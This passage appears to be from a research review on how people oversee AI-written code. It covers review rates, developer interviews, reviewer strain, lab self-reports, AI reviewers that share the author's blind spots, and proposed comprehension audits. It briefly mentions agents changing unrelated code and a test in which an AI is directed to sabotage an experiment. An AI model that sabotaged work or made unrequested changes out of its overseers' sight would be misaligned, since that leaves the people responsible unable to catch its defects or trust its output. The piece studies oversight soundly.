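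This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. As a simplified example, suppose project A reviews 90% of its changes and project B reviews 50%, whether people or AI wrote them. A merges 900 changes written by people and 100 written by AI, and B merges 100 of each. Across both projects, people reviewed 86% of the human-written changes and 70% of the AI-written ones, though neither project treats AI code differently. If the projects have the same number of contributors, they count equally, and the average rate is 70% for both kinds of change.

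The real gap therefore probably comes from differences in how much projects use AI, not from reviewers neglecting changes because an AI wrote them. Whatever the reason, the larger group of unreviewed changes still goes into the software.

Review was much rarer for what Bodkin and colleagues call *fleet operators*, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, or more than three a day. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 24% by March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and didn't check what the changes contained. Some changes may be routine updates that need little review, and some may not involve AI.

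Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, to 36% of the early 2024 level on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% on changes without such signs. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or AI reviewers may now make the small remarks that people used to make. Longer changes also reduce the number of comments per line, even if the reviewer reads just as carefully. The comparison between the two groups is less clear because many AI tools leave no trace, so some changes in the second group were probably AI-written.

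*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger contrast in a different set of open-source projects. In those projects, 79% of merged pull requests that a person had produced with an AI agent got no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 19.8% of those produced without one. Gao and colleagues suspect people used agents for easier tasks, but didn't compare the tasks.

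Their results also depend on who counts as the author. When an agent submitted changes from its own account, fewer than 2% of the merged changes had no human review or comment. But the person who gave the agent the task isn't counted as the author of those changes, so her remarks count as outside review, which they wouldn't if she submitted the same code under her own name.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They know of no research on how people could oversee so much output, since work on scalable oversight mostly addresses systems more skilled than their supervisors. The code review records support their claim about volume. But their argument is about what experts can understand, and the person who approves a change is often not an expert in the code involved.

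### How developers supervise an agent

Pull request logs begin when the work is nearly finished. To learn what happens earlier, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used agents at least weekly. They identified four kinds of oversight work, two of which take place before the agent starts.

*A priori control* means setting limits in advance. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept a file of instructions that explained the project to the agent. In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent work out a design together and divide the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Some developers wrote the most important lines themselves and let the agent do the rest.

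*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The developers rarely did this. Their tasks were small, so they could wait for the result. One had also found that a confused agent seldom recovered after a correction, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about *post hoc review*, which means checking the finished work. Reading an agent's code took longer than reading their own. They also felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed something unrelated. If a change takes half an hour to read and needs three corrections, the developer spends two hours reading it.

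To save time, the developers took four shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated code as correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed the changes and the agent's summary of them. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but he admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go".

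Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. This is fair, since nobody can read everything, but some of the shortcuts are much safer than others. Relying on tests makes sense if someone who knows what the software must do has written or checked them. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have misunderstood the task the same way in both, and the tests would then miss the defect. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the riskiest shortcut, because developers then check least where they are least able to recognise a mistake.

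The developers also matched their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" when he only needed a demonstration. This informal triage works as long as nobody later turns the demonstration into a product.

These were experienced people at well-resourced companies, and 12 of them worked at the same one. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, so waiting for the finished result now leaves more time for an agent to go wrong and more output to read.

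### The strain on reviewers

A year later, Newman and colleagues asked developers how reviewing had changed since AI began writing code. Of those who answered, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% felt it less often. Reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Asked whether reviewing left them more mentally drained than before, 56% agreed and 24% disagreed.

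Some of the pressure came from managers. One interviewee said leaders assumed AI could finish a job in 40 minutes and left no time for reviewing the result. Another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, which gives developers a reason to want quick approvals.

Some authors had also stopped doing their part of the review. One interviewee described commenting on a change whose author took no responsibility for the code and passed his comments to an agent, so he was in effect coaching an AI that couldn't carry them out.

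This may also affect future supervisors. Sixty-two percent of respondents agreed that reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. If a beginner submits a change and an agent reads the expert's comments in her place, she loses one way to gain the judgement that Bainbridge feared later generations would lack.

The survey relies on people's memories of what reviewing used to be like, and it can't show how many more defects got through. But many reviewers say they would have liked to look harder, which suggests that some of the quick approvals at the company He and colleagues studied didn't mean reviewers thought the code was safe.

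### What the laboratories report about themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI systems use them heavily in their own research. According to figures Bodkin and colleagues collect, Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google and OpenAI report 75% and 80% for their own code. Anthropic also says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. It defines leading a task as completing most of the work from a general request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

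All these figures come from companies describing products they sell, and the figures make those products look good. The share of code that an AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it does. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by April 2026, but each developer's output had only about doubled.

The figures also don't measure how well people supervise. An employee who studies every line Claude writes and one who approves it all unread would count equally toward the 80%, because the definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. Anthropic and OpenAI also report how often people intervene in an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues consider intervention rates the closest thing to a published measure of understanding, but these rates don't distinguish a researcher who found a flaw in the code from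 one who saw the program crash and asked the agent to try again. Approval rates for an agent's actions would be as ambiguous as override rates.

Some employees say they read less. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described stages of AI adoption by companies. He placed Anthropic at a stage where people step in only when something unusual happens, and said it was moving towards one where Claude starts most of the agents itself. A few employees' accounts can't represent their whole companies, but these are consistent with the trend in the figures.

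### AI that reviews AI

If people can't read all the code, a company can have another AI read it. Some companies leave review entirely to AI. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the software company StrongDM that people *must not* review its code. Other organizations, such as the Debian project, require a person to review every change.

Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about AI review, 78% thought it had made their reviews better and 4% thought it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. Yet developers who used AI review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to look for help.

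AI review may also attract more pull requests for people to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted the AI reviewer GitHub introduced in February 2025. At first, both people and automated accounts submitted many more pull requests, which added to the work of the human maintainers, who still made the final decisions. Over time, people submitted fewer, but the increase from automated accounts continued. Maintainers handled people's pull requests faster than before and automated ones more slowly.

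An AI reviewer that shortens each review can still add to the total load, breaking Simon's rule, if its quick feedback encourages enough extra submissions. However, most of the automated accounts that Xu and colleagues studied followed fixed rules, for example to carry out scheduled maintenance. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well one AI reviews another's code. Projects also chose whether to adopt the reviewer, and those expecting a busy period may have been more likely to adopt it.

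Some of the developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed trusted AI review to clear up small defects, so that they could think about whether the change was a good idea. They found it weaker where the right answer depended on things that only the team knew. For instance, in old code that mixes outdated and current styles, an AI may be unable to determine which style to follow. These are impressions, but a company could measure what its AI reviewer catches by planting known defects of several kinds, as it could with human reviewers.

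The greatest danger is that the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI author. Suppose agents write 10,000 changes that contain 200 defects. In 150 cases the agent made a slip, such as leaving out a line, and in 50 it misunderstood what the customer wanted. The AI reviewer catches 80% of the slips and misses 30. It interprets the request much as the author did, so it catches only 10% of the misunderstandings and misses 45.

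The company then has the same AI review everything again. If it catches 80% of the remaining slips but no further misunderstandings, 51 defects are left after this review and about 46 after a third. More such reviews will never reduce the number below 45. A person who caught only half of the remaining misunderstandings would remove 22 or 23 of them. But she would now be looking for fewer than one defect in every 100 changes, and people are bad at noticing rare errors.

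An AI reviewer is therefore most useful if it is likely to make different mistakes from the author. The company could use a model from another developer, give the reviewer the customer's original request instead of the author's explanation, or have it run the program on real data. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same request to two different agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This is sensible if the agents tend to fail on different tasks. Auditing a random sample of the changes the AI reviewer approved would help show which mistakes it shares with the author.

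### Examining the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of sampling, the *comprehension audit*, in which independent experts pick a piece of research or software at an AI company and check whether the people responsible for it understand it.

The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to study. The team answers questions for up to about ninety minutes, much as a student defends a thesis. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. Each important aspect of the design, the code and the way the work was done needs at least one team member who can explain it. They don't have to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

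If the team fails, the company must stop developing that piece of work and pause any release that depends on it until the team shows that it understands. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, and nobody may punish individuals for their answers.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A team has built software, mostly written by agents, that runs many experiments and automatically passes on the AI model with the best score. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if an experiment stops early, he replies that the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague then checks the code and finds that the software fills in the missing results with the median of the other experiments, so an unfinished experiment can beat a finished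 one. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit even though people had reviewed every one of its pull requests.

The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, not to find every case. If a quarter of the company's work would fail an audit, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

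Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 per audit, and 150 hours of the company staff's time. The staff's share is small, but the auditors must know as much as the researchers they question, and few such people are independent of the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promised to let the evaluators test whether staff understand the work.

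Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. A team could understand its work and still do it badly. In another invented case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the better-looking result. He passes the audit because he can say what he did and admits that he can't justify it. Passing also doesn't show that the team will have time to read next month's code. People can sometimes supervise by results, so Bodkin and colleagues are not always right that approval without understanding is "meaningless". Their argument is stronger for AI research, where a flaw in the training software may reach a finished model unnoticed.

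A company could instead, or in addition, direct an AI to sabotage an experiment and see whether the company's safeguards catch it. Bodkin and colleagues attribute this approach to Chan and others, but object that it mainly tests automated safeguards and not whether people understand the work.

Even a trial of the audits would be hard to interpret if the auditors found few gaps in the staff's understanding. The staff might understand their work well, or the audit might be bad at exposing ignorance. The auditors could test the audit beforehand by asking some volunteers to study a piece of agent-written software and others only to skim it, then questioning them all without knowing who had done which.
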